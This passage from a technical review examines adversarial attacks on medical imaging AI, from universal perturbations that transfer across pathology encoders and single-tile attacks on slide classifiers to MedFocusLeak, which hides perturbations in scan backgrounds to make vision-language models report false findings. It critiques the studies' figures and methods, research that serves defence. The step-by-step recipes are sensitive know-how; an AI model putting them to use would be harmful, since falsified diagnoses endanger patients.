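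An attacker can also use several source encoders. In another experiment, the team drew the source at random from a pool of encoders and switched it every eight steps. The attack always damaged encoders in the pool more than those outside it. Larger pools made the damage to outside encoders broader and more even, but reduced the damage to each encoder inside. Wang and colleagues explain that a pattern fitted to many models must exploit what they have in common, while the models' conflicting gradients stop it from exploiting the peculiarities of any one. The evidence is most limited for the largest pools, because a pool of six encoders would leave only one outside to test.

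The attack used no weights or gradients from the target encoders, but it may not have been fully black-box, because the team may have used results on those encoders to choose its settings. Damage to the source encoder kept increasing with θ, while damage to the others was greatest at θ = 10, the value the team used throughout. If they chose it for that reason, an attacker who could not measure results on the hidden model might do somewhat worse. The attacker could still tune θ on other public encoders, so the advantage of tuning on the targets is probably small.

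Collecting more tiles would not have helped the attacker. Patterns fitted to 1,800, 2,700 or the full 100,000 tiles did no better than the one fitted to 900.

### Other tissues and convolutional networks

A pattern fitted to colorectal tiles also lowered the foundation models' performance on tissue from other organs. Wang and colleagues added it unchanged to tiles from six tumour types in The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), including kidney, bladder and cervical tumours, and the models lost between 16.1 and 51.6 percentage points. Their preprint had reported a drop of about 20% across all models on the same six types. The journal article doesn't explain the change, and its range is so much wider that rounding is unlikely to be the reason.

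The pattern again greatly reduced accuracy on four more collections of breast, stomach, and lung and colon tissue images. The lowest accuracies were about 14% on the stomach images and 22% on LC25000, the lung and colon collection.

The same pattern also fooled two convolutional networks for pathology, KimiaNet and CSCO, although the team had computed it on a vision transformer:

| Network and dataset | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Drop in points |
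|---|---|---|---|
| KimiaNet, LC25000 | 92.75% | 46.89% | 45.9 |
| CSCO, LC25000 | 83.14% | 20.01% | 63.1 |
| KimiaNet, TCGA | 87.21% | 57.51% | 29.7 |
| CSCO, TCGA | 51.03% | 11.59% | 39.4 |

On the TCGA tiles, both drops are within the range for the transformers. Neither design offered much protection there, which counts against the claim by Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues that transformers are inherently protected, but their tests used far smaller attack budgets.

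Two details weaken the evidence from the convolutional networks. CSCO classified barely half of the clean TCGA tiles correctly, so it was already a poor model for that task. Wang and colleagues also describe their random-noise test only for the foundation models. Convolutional networks may be more sensitive to random noise, in which case random noise alone would have caused some of these drops.

### Patterns for one tile, one class or all tiles

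A pattern can fail to generalise to new images, new models, or both. To test generalisation to new images, Wang and colleagues compared UTAP with patterns for a single tile and for a single tissue class, all computed and tested on UNI2-h. They also tried Feature Importance-aware attack (FIA), an existing method that disrupts the features most important for recognising an object.

| Pattern fitted to | Accuracy on the tiles used for fitting | Accuracy on new tiles |
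|---|---|---|
| One tile | 0.00% | 95.00% |
| One tile, with FIA | 0.8% | 89.5% |
| One tissue class | 1.42% | 29.80% (same class) |
| All tiles (UTAP) | 14.10% | 12.27% |

More specific patterns did more damage to the tiles they were made for and less to other tiles. A pattern made for one tile reduced accuracy on other tiles by only 2.4 points. Patterns made for one class worked on new tiles of that class but had little effect on other classes.

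Some of this contrast may come from the objective, because the tile and class patterns maximised the classification loss, whereas UTAP minimised cosine similarity. A universal pattern that maximised the classification loss would show how much each choice contributes. The team built one for its ablation but compared it with UTAP only for transfer between models.

The table also contains no evidence on transfer between encoders. Wang and colleagues write that highly tailored patterns are limited in both universality and transferability, but for these patterns they report results only on new images. But in their own FGSM test, which made a separate perturbation for every tile, perturbations built on UNI2-h did almost as much damage to Virchow2. Someone who holds a copy of a patient's slide might therefore be able to attack a hidden encoder with tile-specific patterns, especially with the masking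 and attention techniques that helped UTAP.

### Why does the pattern transfer?

In the preprint, Wang and colleagues suggested that independently trained encoders had converged on a similar way of representing tissue, and that UTAP exploits this similarity. Research on the encoders' similarity only partly supports this idea.

*MOSAIC* (Chanda and Madiraju, 2026) tested whether one pathology encoder's features for a tile could be used to find the same tile among 5,000 encoded by another. With the original features, the search did no better than chance. With each encoder's features mapped linearly into a shared 64-dimensional space, the best method ranked the correct tile first 99.7% of the time. The encoders therefore contain much of the same information but arrange it differently. UTAP can still transfer between them because it doesn't depend on how the target arranges its features, only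 on both encoders responding strongly to the same pixel pattern.

The pattern from UNI2-h did much more damage to Virchow2 than to Prov-GigaPath, though, which is nearly the opposite of what we would expect if attacks transferred best between similar encoders. *Comparing Computational Pathology Foundation Models using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Mishra and Lotter, 2025) compared encoders on 50,000 tiles from four cancer types, split into five batches. It measured the distance between the features of every pair of tiles within a batch, then checked whether two encoders ranked those distances alike. UNI2 was most similar to Prov-GigaPath, with a rank correlation of 0.555, while Virchow2 was less similar to UNI2 than to any other pathology encoder.

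The encoders may still share a weakness despite this mismatch. Mishra and Lotter compared how encoders represent ordinary tiles, and two encoders that represent those differently may still respond alike to a pattern that never occurs in tissue. The result also depends somewhat on the measure. UNI2's average similarity to the other pathology encoders was 0.421 when they compared features by distance and 0.527 when they used correlation. Still, similarity on clean tiles, at least by these measures, seems to be a poor predictor of which encoder an attack will fool.

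Network design fits the four results better. According to Chanda and Madiraju, UNI2-h, Virchow and Virchow2 are all ViT-H/14 networks, "huge" vision transformers that read an image in squares of 14 × 14 pixels. The accuracy of these three fell to between 12% and 26%. Prov-GigaPath, a larger type, kept 49%, and CONCH, a much smaller one with squares of 16 pixels, kept 79%. Bortsova and colleagues likewise found that attacks on earlier medical classifiers transferred better between networks of the same design. Virchow and Virchow2 had almost the same accuracy after the attack, even though Chanda and Madiraju found their features less alike than those of other encoders in the same group. Still, the encoders also differ in training data, size and developer, and four targets are too few to separate these influences.

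In the journal article, Wang and colleagues offer a more specific explanation, based on two features of the pattern that are visible at high contrast. The first is a grid, which they trace to the squares into which a transformer divides the image. The second is a scattering of small dark shapes that look like cell nuclei. The standard stain in pathology makes nuclei dark, and their shape and density are central to diagnosis. The team proposes that every pathology encoder has learned to attend to nuclei, and that the false ones divert that attention.

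The grid may simply come from the random masks, which switch whole squares of the pattern on and off. These squares are 14 × 14 pixels and line up with the encoder's own, so masking alone could leave visible edges between neighbouring squares. The convolutional networks have no such grid, so the pattern must be able to damage them without lining up with one. Shifting the pattern by seven pixels and measuring how much of the effect on each encoder disappears would test how much alignment matters, but none of the reported ablations does this. The result would also matter to an attacker who alters a slide before software cuts it into tiles and so can't be sure where the cuts will fall.

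Grid size might help explain CONCH's resistance, since its squares are larger than those of UNI2-h. Chanda and Madiraju list Prov-GigaPath's squares as 14 pixels wide, and if that is right, grid size can't explain why the attack affected it less than Virchow2. The figure is worth checking against the model's published configuration, because a 16-pixel grid would make the explanation considerably stronger. Resizing is another possible cause. Wang and colleagues passed the tiles through each encoder's own preprocessing, and any encoder that enlarges or shrinks a tile would also distort the pattern.

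The idea of false nuclei fits the attack's success on many organs and on convolutional networks, because nuclei appear in nearly all tissue and any pathology model has to recognise them. However, the pattern can darken a spot by at most 20 grey levels, so a false nucleus would be faint compared with most real ones. Chanda and Madiraju also found that encoders agree less as magnification increases and cells become easier to see. On a common similarity measure, where 1 is perfect agreement, the average for five encoders fell from 0.609 at 5× magnification to 0.553 at 20×, the magnification of the colorectal tiles. The decline is modest, but it suggests that the encoders differ most on cell detail.

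For now, the false-nuclei explanation is a reasonable guess based on appearance. Adding faint nucleus-like spots at random positions, with the same perturbation budget, would test it directly. Trying UTAP on a general encoder such as DINOv2 with everyday photographs would also test it, because if the pattern worked there too, nuclei could not be the main reason.

### Can a person see the pattern?

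Wang and colleagues describe UTAP as visually imperceptible in their abstract and as almost indistinguishable in their colorectal examples. But they also report that the same pattern caused "clear visual perturbations" on the TCGA tiles, which they use to show that the attack works beyond colorectal tissue. Part of the evidence that the attack works therefore comes from images where it was visible.

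A budget of 20 grey levels is large for this field, eight times the 2.5 grey levels that Bortsova and colleagues found almost invisible on pathology tiles. The large budget helps the attacker in one way, because the pattern easily survives 8-bit rounding. When the team varied the budget, larger budgets did steadily more damage on every encoder but also made the pattern more visible. A less visible version would therefore be less effective, though probably still much more harmful than random noise.

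The pattern's grid and dark specks are probably easier to see against empty glass or fat than against busy tissue, which can hide small changes. In a whole-slide image, the same 224-pixel pattern would also repeat in every tile, so a pathologist who zoomed out might notice a regular texture that isn't visible in any single tile.

Wang and colleagues did not report a test with pathologists, so their claim that the changes are "imperceptible" is based on their own impression of example images. In a proper test, pathologists would view a mix of clean and attacked images at the magnifications they normally use and identify the ones that look altered.

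### Replications and other transfer tests

The evidence that a single pattern disables many pathology foundation models comes from one laboratory, and no independent group appears to have published a replication of UTAP. Replicating it should be fairly easy, because the seven main encoders and the colorectal tiles are public, the team has shared its code, and a pattern takes only minutes to compute.

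*Hierarchical Self-Supervised Adversarial Training for Robust Vision Models in Histopathology* (2025) reports another transfer test on pathology images, with each of its vision models used in turn as source and target. All the targets had undergone adversarial training, which exposes a model to attacked images while it learns. Transferred attacks reduced performance by about 3 to 4% on average when the target had the paper's new form of this training, and by about 25 to 30% when it had an earlier form. These numbers are not comparable with UTAP's, which come from encoders without adversarial training. But the larger drops are independent evidence that attacks can transfer between pathology models even when the target has had some adversarial training.

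## Can changing a few tiles alter the diagnosis of a whole slide?

UTAP is harmful when an attacker adds it to every tile of a slide, which can contain thousands. Altering only a few tiles would leave much less for a pathologist to notice. Whether a few are enough to change the diagnosis depends on the slide model's aggregator, which can dilute a change in one tile until it has no effect or amplify it until it determines the result.

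### Dilution and amplification

The simplest aggregator takes a plain average. If fᵢ is the feature list of tile i and N is the number of tiles, the slide description z is:

z = (1/N) Σᵢ fᵢ

In a slide with 1,000 tiles, an attack on one tile moves z by a thousandth of the change in that tile's features. Many slide models use attention weighting instead:

z = Σᵢ aᵢ fᵢ, where aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

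A small network computes a score sᵢ from each tile's features, and the formula turns the scores into weights aᵢ that add up to 1. If the weights stay the same, z changes by aᵢ times the change in the tile's features. But the score depends on those features, so an attack can also raise the tile's weight.

In an invented example, one feature has the value 1 in all 1,000 tiles, and an attack raises it to 11 in a single tile.

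| Aggregator | Weight of the attacked tile | Slide feature after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.001 | 1.01 |
| Attention, tile already has a weight of 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.5 |
| Attention, equal weights at first, attack adds 7 to the tile's score | 0.52 | 6.2 |

Adding 7 to a score multiplies exp(s) by about 1,100, so the attacked tile counts for more than the other 999 together.

Attention weights in trained models are often very uneven, even without an attack. In *Interpreting Vulnerabilities of Multi-Instance Learning to Adversarial Perturbations*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2022) trained an attention model on groups of handwritten digits and found that the vast majority of items had weights near zero. In pathology, *ASMIL*, which proposes a more stable form of attention, lists over-concentrated weights as a known problem of slide classifiers.

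In *Combating Extreme Adversarial Vulnerabilities in WSI Classification*, Yao (2022) attacked CLAM, an attention-based classifier that predates the slide-level foundation models, on the task of distinguishing two types of lung cancer. The attack applied one FGSM step to only the tiles with the highest attention weights. Changing fewer than 20 tiles per slide, out of an average of 13,255, by about 3 grey levels significantly reduced accuracy. Attacks on older slide classifiers, which combined separate predictions from each tile, had to change a large share of the tiles.

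In most of the successful attacks, one or more of the altered tiles received an extremely high attention weight, which Yao calls attention hijacking. But beyond a certain strength, larger changes did less damage because the altered tiles lost attention. A second gradient step that kept the weights near their original values reduced these shifts in weight and made the attack harder to detect from the attention map.

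Li and Su (2026), in *GCE-MIL*, found that removing the most heavily weighted tiles barely changed a model's prediction, presumably because many other tiles held the same evidence. A high weight therefore doesn't always mean that a tile decides the prediction. The result suggests some built-in protection against losing a few tiles, but it is weaker evidence about attacks, because an attacker adds false evidence instead of removing true evidence.

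Plain averaging across tiles would dilute both such an attack and a real finding. A small metastasis may fill only a handful of tiles, so a model must be somewhat sensitive to single tiles to detect it.

### One altered tile per slide

Liu and colleagues tested three slide-level foundation models, each with a different aggregator. *CARE* (2026), which introduces a rival model, describes CHIEF's aggregator as combining attention weighting with a text description of the organ the tissue came from. PRISM uses a perceiver, in which a small set of learned queries gathers information from the tiles. TITAN uses a transformer, which relates the tiles to one another, so altering one tile can also change what the others contribute.

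Liu and colleagues chose one 512 × 512-pixel tile at random from each slide, about 0.1% of the total, and changed its pixel values by a stated maximum of 4/255. They then gave the altered slide description to classifiers for six tasks, which the attack had not used. For each task, they tested 300 slides that the classifier had not trained on, and they repeated each attack four times with new random tiles.

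They compared four methods: the one-step FGSM, the basic iterative method (BIM), the momentum iterative method (MIM), and the Carlini and Wagner attack (C&W). BIM is closely related to PGD, and MIM also carries over part of the direction from earlier steps. C&W searches for a small perturbation with a large effect. The table gives accuracy without an attack, then under whichever method reduced it most.

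| Task | CHIEF | PRISM | TITAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, oestrogen receptor status | 87.6% → 87.3% | 83.3% → 57.1% | 85.6% → 79.5% |
| Kidney cancer, three types | 96.4% → 92.8% | 90.0% → 44.4% | 94.5% → 79.1% |
| Lung cancer, two types | 93.1% → 91.6% | 93.1% → 54.5% | 96.2% → 80.9% |
| Lymph node, tumour or none | 84.3% → 51.3% | 95.3% → 45.4% | 98.3% → 41.8% |
| Brain tumour, twelve types | 90.6% → 85.8% | 89.9% → 28.3% | 95.9% → 66.6% |
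| Brain tumour, IDH mutation | 91.1% → 89.6% | 88.6% → 51.5% | 92.0% → 82.8% |

Altering one tile made PRISM unreliable on every task. CHIEF lost less than 5 points on five tasks but 33 points on lymph nodes. Its losses may have differed because a kidney or lung tumour usually fills much of its slide, so many unaltered tiles still support the right answer. Finding a metastasis depends on a few tiles, and a model trained to do it may react as strongly to one altered tile as to a real metastasis.

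### False alarms or missed tumours?

The lymph node slides come from Camelyon16, a public collection in which pathologists have outlined the tumours, so Liu and colleagues could compare attacks on tumour tiles with attacks on normal ones. For each model, they chose 16 random tiles from every slide it had classified correctly and attacked the tiles one at a time.

Attacks succeeded more often on slides without a tumour. On slides with a tumour, the success rate was relatively low whether the altered tile showed tumour or normal tissue. One would expect this from a tumour detector, because one convincing tumour tile is enough to justify a positive answer, while an attacker trying to hide a tumour has to outweigh all the unaltered tumour tiles.

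The accuracies also suggest that the attack mainly turned healthy slides into false alarms. About 40% of the Camelyon16 slides contain a tumour (160 of 399), so a model that labelled every slide "tumour" would be about 40% accurate. TITAN scored 41.8% with one altered tile, and all three models scored between 36% and 42% when the team altered eight tiles together. Reporting false alarms and missed tumours separately would settle this.

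Still, altering a normal tile in a tumour slide sometimes changed the answer to "normal", which Liu and colleagues found counterintuitive. Attention hijacking could explain this, because if the altered tile takes most of the weight, the unaltered tumour tiles lose theirs. Comparing the tile weights before and after the attack would test this in CHIEF, which gives each tile an explicit weight.

### More tiles or larger changes

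An attacker can alter more tiles or alter one tile more strongly. Liu and colleagues tested both approaches with MIM on two tasks. The table compares accuracy when one tile is altered with accuracy when eight are optimised jointly. It also compares accuracy when one tile is changed by up to 4 grey levels and by up to 64.

| Task and model | 1 tile | 8 tiles | 4 grey levels | 64 grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
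| Kidney, CHIEF | 94.2% | 71.5% | 89.8% | 89.6% |
| Kidney, PRISM | 56.7% | 33.7% | 66.4% | 51.3% |
| Kidney, TITAN | 79.7% | 26.8% | 81.7% | 76.4% |
| Lymph node, CHIEF | 61.7% | 42.0% | 63.6% | 47.5% |
| Lymph node, PRISM | 56.0% | 38.6% | 58.8% | 56.8% |
| Lymph node, TITAN | 42.6% | 35.9% | 50.9% | 41.7% |

In every row except the last, altering eight tiles instead of one reduced accuracy more than making the change to a single tile sixteen times larger. In the last row, TITAN already had little accuracy left to lose. The difference was greatest for TITAN on kidney cancer, which lost another 53 points with eight tiles but only 5 with the larger change. A likely reason is that a single tile's features can shift by only a limited amount and its weight can never exceed 1, whereas each new tile adds its own contribution.

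Altering more tiles also makes the attack harder to notice. A change of 64 grey levels would be easy to see in the affected tile, but eight faintly altered tiles among thousands would be hard to find, especially since pathologists do most of their routine work at low magnification, as Yao points out.

The team also compared joint optimisation with altering the tiles one after another, which needs less computing power. Neither attack was consistently more effective. With eight tiles altered on kidney cancer slides, CHIEF scored 71.5% under the joint attack and 80.4% under the sequential one, but PRISM did worse under the sequential attack.

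### Problems with the figures

The largest drop in accuracy in the paper's table is 61.65 points, for PRISM on the twelve brain tumour types, although the abstract and main text both describe a loss of up to 20%. The main text gives lymph node tumour detection as its example of the 20% loss, but TITAN's accuracy fell by 56.54 points on that task, and by 24.75 points even under C&W, usually the weakest of the four attacks.

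The stated limit of 4/255 is doubtful too. For kidney cancer and lymph nodes, all six averages and all six standard deviations for MIM in the main table match, to the second decimal place, those that an appendix lists for 16/255. The appendix lists different results for 4/255, although the stated settings (20 steps of one grey level each) should make that experiment the same as the main one. Either the main experiment used 16/255, or someone copied the wrong column.

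The same confusion may affect the test with more tiles. Its one-tile results should roughly match those for 4 grey levels, since both are for MIM on a single tile at the default limit, but the two results for PRISM on kidney cancer differ by almost 10 points. In five of the six rows, the one-tile result is closer to the appendix's figure for 16 grey levels than to the one for 4.

The main finding holds despite this. In the appendix, at a budget of 4/255, TITAN still lost 47 points on lymph nodes and PRISM lost 24 on kidney cancer. But the appendix separates results by budget only for MIM, so it is unclear whether the 61.65-point drop under FGSM occurred at 4 grey levels or 16.

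A third problem is that FGSM did the most damage in 11 of the 18 combinations of model and task. Against PRISM on the twelve brain tumour types, accuracy was 28.3% under FGSM, 35.3% under BIM and 49.3% under MIM. As in the kidney tests by Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues, the iterated attacks may not have been at full strength.

The iterated attacks may have worked properly and still caused fewer wrong answers than FGSM, because the attacks maximise how far the slide description moves, not the number of wrong answers. A larger movement may happen to leave more slides on the correct side of a classifier's boundary. Comparing how far each method moved the descriptions would show which explanation is right. If FGSM also moved them furthest, the iterated attacks were not working properly.

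Liu and colleagues' formula for FGSM is also incomplete. It starts from the unaltered tile, where the gradient is zero, so something else, such as random noise, must have supplied the first direction. The team has published its code, so other researchers can check this.

Finally, the success rates for TITAN have implausible standard deviations. On lymph nodes under FGSM, the standard deviation between repeats was 0.64 points for accuracy but 25.57 for the success rate. TITAN classified 98% of these slides correctly before the attack, so the two measures should vary by nearly the same amount. The accuracies are therefore safer to use.

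These doubts apply most to CHIEF's apparent robustness, because a small drop in performance may only mean that the attack was weak. A large drop is a real failure of the model even if the attack was flawed.

### Are larger models easier to attack?

Liu and colleagues rank CHIEF as the most robust model, followed by TITAN and then PRISM, and note that the smaller models are more robust. Counting encoder and aggregator together, CHIEF has about 29 million parameters, TITAN 465 million and PRISM 1.19 billion. They suggest that larger models have more complex decision boundaries and steeper gradients, so small changes in the input grow more easily.

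Three models are too few to establish this. If size had no influence, the models' ranking would match their order by size one time in six by chance. The models also differ in their training, their tile encoders and the way they combine tiles. For example, CHIEF's description of a slide includes text about the organ, which changing the pixels cannot affect.

The models' ranking also changes with the task and the attack. TITAN lost more accuracy than PRISM on lymph nodes under all four attacks, and on four of the six tasks under C&W.

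Results for single tiles don't show a consistent effect of model size. In *THUNDER* (2025), a benchmark for tile encoders, attacks reduced performance by 53.0 points for Hibou-B and 39.9 for the larger Hibou-L, but by 34.9 for Phikon and 46.0 for the larger Phikon-v2. TITAN's performance fell by 77.0 points, far more than any of these. If that drop reflects TITAN's tile encoder, part of the model's weakness at slide level may arise before aggregation. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the effects of the encoder and the aggregator. Pairing the same encoder with several aggregators, and the same aggregator with several encoders, would separate them.

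### One pattern on every tile

Published attacks on slide-level foundation models still appear rare. In the other recent test, Wang and colleagues added a universal pattern to every tile read by SlideChat. They computed it on SlideChat's own encoder, CONCH, so the result shows how an attack spreads through a slide-level system but not whether it transfers to an unknown encoder.

| SlideChat's accuracy on | Clean slides | Pattern on every tile | Drop in points |
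|---|---|---|---|
| Oestrogen receptor status | 79.3% | 60.6% | 18.7 |
| Progesterone receptor status | 70.4% | 61.2% | 9.2 |
| All slide tasks | 54.2% | 49.1% | 5.1 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that slide-level aggregation does not reduce the damage and that the disruptions accumulate. The first conclusion is right, and even plain averaging would not have helped. If the pattern moves the features of all 1,000 tiles in the same direction, their average moves by the full amount. Averaging protects a slide only when most of its tiles are intact.

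The attack altered every tile, but SlideChat's accuracy across all tasks fell by only 5.1 points. If the effects of the altered tiles accumulated, the overall loss should have been large, so the result doesn't support accumulation. The drop may have been small partly because SlideChat was right only about half the time before the attack, which left less accuracy to lose.

In the breast cancer collection that Liu and colleagues used, 77% of slides were oestrogen receptor-positive. If SlideChat's test slides had a similar mix, a model that always answered "positive" would have scored almost as well as SlideChat did on clean slides. The drop to 60.6% would then show that the attack changed many answers, but not that SlideChat had been using the tissue to determine receptor status beforehand.

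Altering one tile reduced PRISM's performance by 26 to 62 points, far more than SlideChat lost overall when every tile was altered. The models and tasks differed, but so did the attackers' access. For PRISM, Liu and colleagues fitted each perturbation to its slide and computed gradients through both the encoder and the aggregator, whereas the SlideChat attack used the same pattern on every slide and designed it using only the encoder. Running both attacks on the same slide-level model would show how much an attacker gains from access to the aggregator.

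## How have models for radiology and other kinds of imaging been fooled?

In pathology, researchers have mostly attacked image encoders, because many tools share a few public ones. Outside pathology, most recent attacks target vision-language models that answer questions about a scan or write a report on it. Researchers have studied radiology encoders and segmentation models less, and some of the evidence on them is indirect.

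### Encoders and segmentation models

No attack study appears to exist for several well-known models, including RETFound (an encoder for retinal photographs), RAD-DINO (an encoder for chest X-rays) and MedSAM (a version of SAM retrained on medical images). The same seems true of encoders for whole CT and MRI volumes. This lack of studies is not evidence that the models are robust. Finlayson and colleagues easily fooled older retinal and chest X-ray classifiers, and Pulfer and colleagues easily fooled DINOv2, whose training method RAD-DINO uses.

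There is more evidence on the segmentation of 3D scans. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Volumetric Medical Segmentation Models*, Malik and colleagues (2024) attacked six networks of different designs, including CNNs and transformers. They trained each network separately on each of four sets of scans, so these are not foundation models. Their main measure was the Dice score, which is twice the volume shared by the model's segmentation and the expert's, divided by the sum of the two volumes and expressed as a percentage. A perfect match scores 100.

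The team compared attacks that change pixel values directly, such as PGD, with VAFA, which changes the image's frequency components, the coarse and fine wave patterns that add up to the image. For attacks computed on UNet, a CNN, the table shows UNet's Dice scores on the attacked scans and the average for the other five networks on the same scans.

| Scans | UNet: clean | UNet: PGD | UNet: VAFA | Other five: clean | Other five: PGD | Other five: VAFA |
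|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal CT (BTCV) | 75.7 | 32.1 | 19.5 | 77.4 | 76.1 | 33.9 |
| Abdominal CT (AbdomenCT-1k) | 76.8 | 29.1 | 20.9 | 78.1 | 75.2 | 29.0 |
| Heart MRI (ACDC) | 85.5 | 21.4 | 49.9 | 83.9 | 81.9 | 60.6 |
| Head and neck tumours (Hecktor) | 73.9 | 34.1 | 44.3 | 72.9 | 67.2 | 64.5 |

PGD ruined UNet's outlines but hardly affected the other networks. VAFA transferred to those networks far better on three of the four datasets. Malik and colleagues suggest that frequency changes disturb features that different networks share. They found that changes to low frequencies caused most of the damage.

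PGD and VAFA weren't compared at equal strength, though. PGD could change each pixel by at most 8/255, while VAFA's limit was on a different scale, which doesn't restrict pixel values in the same way. On the heart scans, VAFA may also have acted more like general image damage than like an attack on a particular network. UNet scored 49.9 when the team computed the attack on UNet itself, and between 51.5 and 55.0 when they computed it on any of the other five networks, so the choice of network hardly mattered. Testing random frequency changes of the same strength would show how much of the drop in score comes from optimising the attack.

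Malik and colleagues also gave the attacked scans to SAM-Med3D, a foundation model that adapts SAM to 3D scans. On abdominal CT, its Dice score was 5 to 9 points lower under VAFA than under PGD, depending on the network used to compute the attack. On heart MRI it was 13 to 18 points lower, and on head and neck tumours it was slightly higher. These differences compare the two attacks, so if PGD also lowered the scores, the full loss from VAFA is larger. The team computed all of these attacks on other networks, so the results don't show how SAM-Med3D would perform against attacks computed with its own weights.

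### Hiding the attack in the background

Attackers can target a private vision-language model, like a private encoder, with a perturbation computed on public models. Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026), in *When Background Matters*, tried this with a method they call MedFocusLeak, which leaves the diagnostically important part of the image untouched. Ghosh and colleagues published it in July 2026 at ACL, a major conference on language processing. The attack works as follows:

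1. GPT-4 makes a few small edits to the findings for an image, such as changing "left" to "right" or "mild" to "moderate", so that they become wrong but stay plausible.
2. The software writes the false findings on a blank white image, then adjusts the image and the wording in turn. The result is the target.
3. MedSAM outlines the region that matters for the diagnosis, and a search selects the ten largest squares in the remaining background.
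4. PGD changes the pixels inside those squares, over 300 steps of one grey level each, until random crops of the scan resemble random crops of the target in the features of four public CLIP models. CLIP is a general model that matches photographs with captions.
5. An extra term in the loss draws the model's attention towards the altered squares.

In symbols, the attacker's problem is:

minimise −E[ cos( E(τ(x + M ⊙ δ)), E(τ(x_target)) ) ] + λ ( log A_rest − log A_squares ) over δ, subject to |δ| ≤ 16/255

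The outer E[ ] is an average over random crops τ, and the inner E is the public encoder. M is 1 inside the ten squares and 0 elsewhere. A_squares is the total attention on the squares, A_rest is the attention on everything else, and λ is the weight of the attention term.

For the attention term, Ghosh and colleagues take the attention weights from the last layer in which a model combines image and text. CLIP processes images and text separately and has no such layer, so the weights must have come from another model, which Ghosh and colleagues don't name.

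The paper is also inconsistent about whether the attack changes the user's question. The threat model allows it, and the conclusion describes changes to "both image and text inputs", but the evaluation protocol uses the same prompt for clean and attacked images. The results fit an unchanged question better. In a test of the text component alone, the attacked images still differed measurably from the originals, which could not happen if that component changed only the question. The optimised text therefore probably serves to build the target, and the user's question stays the same.

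#### Scores on six models

The team tested the attack on 1,000 images, including X-rays, CT, MRI, ultrasound, mammograms and close-up skin images. GPT-4 compared each model's findings for the clean and attacked versions of each image, and scored the change on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the average scores next to those of the most successful of five existing attacks.

| Target | Kind of model | MedFocusLeak | Best other attack |
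|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL 8B | General, public weights | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | General, public weights | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| BioMedLlama-Vision | Medical, public weights | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5 | General, closed | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | General, closed | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| MedVLM-R1 | Medical, public weights | 0.40 | 0.35 |

These figures are average scores from a judge, not success rates. The judge's instructions define a score of 0.7 or more as a successful attack, 0.4 to 0.6 as a partial or ambiguous one, and 0.2 to 0.3 as no meaningful change. An average of 0.48 could mean that almost every report changed ambiguously, or that a third of the attacks succeeded with a score of 0.95 and the rest failed with 0.25. The share of images scoring at least 0.7 would be much more informative.

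A low score doesn't prove that a model resisted the attack. The judge had to give nearly 0 when the findings switched to another kind of scan or added unrelated information, because a useful attack has to stay plausible. FOA-Attack, one of the existing attacks, averaged only 0.07 on GPT-5. It may have had no effect, or it may have disturbed the images so much that GPT-5 described something unrelated.

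The judge also compared the model's findings on the attacked image with its findings on the clean image, rather than with the correct findings, so an attack could count as a success even if it changed a wrong answer to a right one. Vision-language models can also give different findings after a harmless change to an image. Testing random noise in the same ten squares would show how much of the score comes from this instability.

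In a second test, Ghosh and colleagues measured an ordinary success rate on 100 chest X-rays that the models had to classify. BioMedLlama-Vision misclassified more than 90% of them under the MedFocusLeak attack. They counted any wrong prediction as a successful attack, so the figure is hard to interpret without the model's error rate on clean images.

BioMedLlama-Vision's scores varied widely by image type, with 0.93 on MRI and 0.29 on mammograms, while GPT-5's stayed between 0.45 and 0.51. In the ultrasound results, the column headings for both models include the word "predicted", so those scores may be estimates. This matters little for GPT-5, whose average over the other five image types is also 0.48.

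#### Which parts of the attack matter

The team removed or weakened parts of the attack and repeated the test on three models:

| Version of the attack | Qwen2.5-VL | Gemini 2.5 Pro | MedVLM-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, 16/255 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Complete, 8/255 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Complete, 4/255 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Without the attention term | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Without the largest CLIP model | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

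With a budget of 8/255, the scores for Gemini and MedVLM-R1 were close to the range that indicates no meaningful change, so the attack on closed models seems to need the larger budget. It also depended heavily on the largest of the four CLIP models, trained by the open-data group LAION. An attacker's choice of public models can matter as much as the method, as it did for pathology encoders.

Ghosh and colleagues conclude from the low scores of MedVLM-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro that models designed for reasoning resist attacks better. Their data can't establish this, since the models also differ in size, training data and image encoder. Testing one model with its reasoning switched on and off would be a fairer comparison.

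#### Could clinicians see the changes?

Three medical interns, supervised by a senior medical expert, rated 30 attacked images of each type for each of three attacks. They scored how misleading the resulting text was from 1 to 5, where 3 meant mildly misleading and 5 meant likely to cause a serious diagnostic error. MedFocusLeak scored 3.94, compared with 3.3 for FOA-Attack and 3.1 for M-Attack, both existing methods.

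Interns rated image quality by comparing each attacked image with the original. MedFocusLeak scored 3.5, M-Attack 3.1 and FOA-Attack 1.5, on a scale where 3 meant "noticeable perturbations yet still interpretable" and 5 meant indistinguishable from the original. MedFocusLeak's score is closer to 3 than to 5, which contradicts the claim that the changes are imperceptible. However, the changes would be harder to spot for someone who saw only the attacked image.

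The paper's automatic measure of visibility is less useful because it compares the features that a medical version of CLIP extracts from the clean and attacked images. This measures how the encoder responds, not what a person sees.

#### Is the background a good place to attack?

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion with everyday photographs. They found that existing attacks transferred poorly partly because they used much of the allowed perturbation on the background. Their own method concentrates the changes on the objects that a caption mentions.

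They also found evidence against one of the ideas behind MedFocusLeak, that different models attend to the same parts of an image. They selected the most important fifth of each image according to CLIP, and did the same for LLaVA, an open vision-language model. The area the two selections shared, divided by the total area they covered, was 0.11, which is what two random selections would give.

The findings may still be compatible because the attacks work differently. Zhang and colleagues' method destroys the evidence for a correct description, so it has to alter the objects themselves, whereas MedFocusLeak adds false evidence, which a vision-language model may use wherever it appears. Moving MedFocusLeak's ten squares onto the diagnostic region, with the same perturbation budget, would test whether targeting the background makes the attack more effective or only keeps the important anatomy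 intact.

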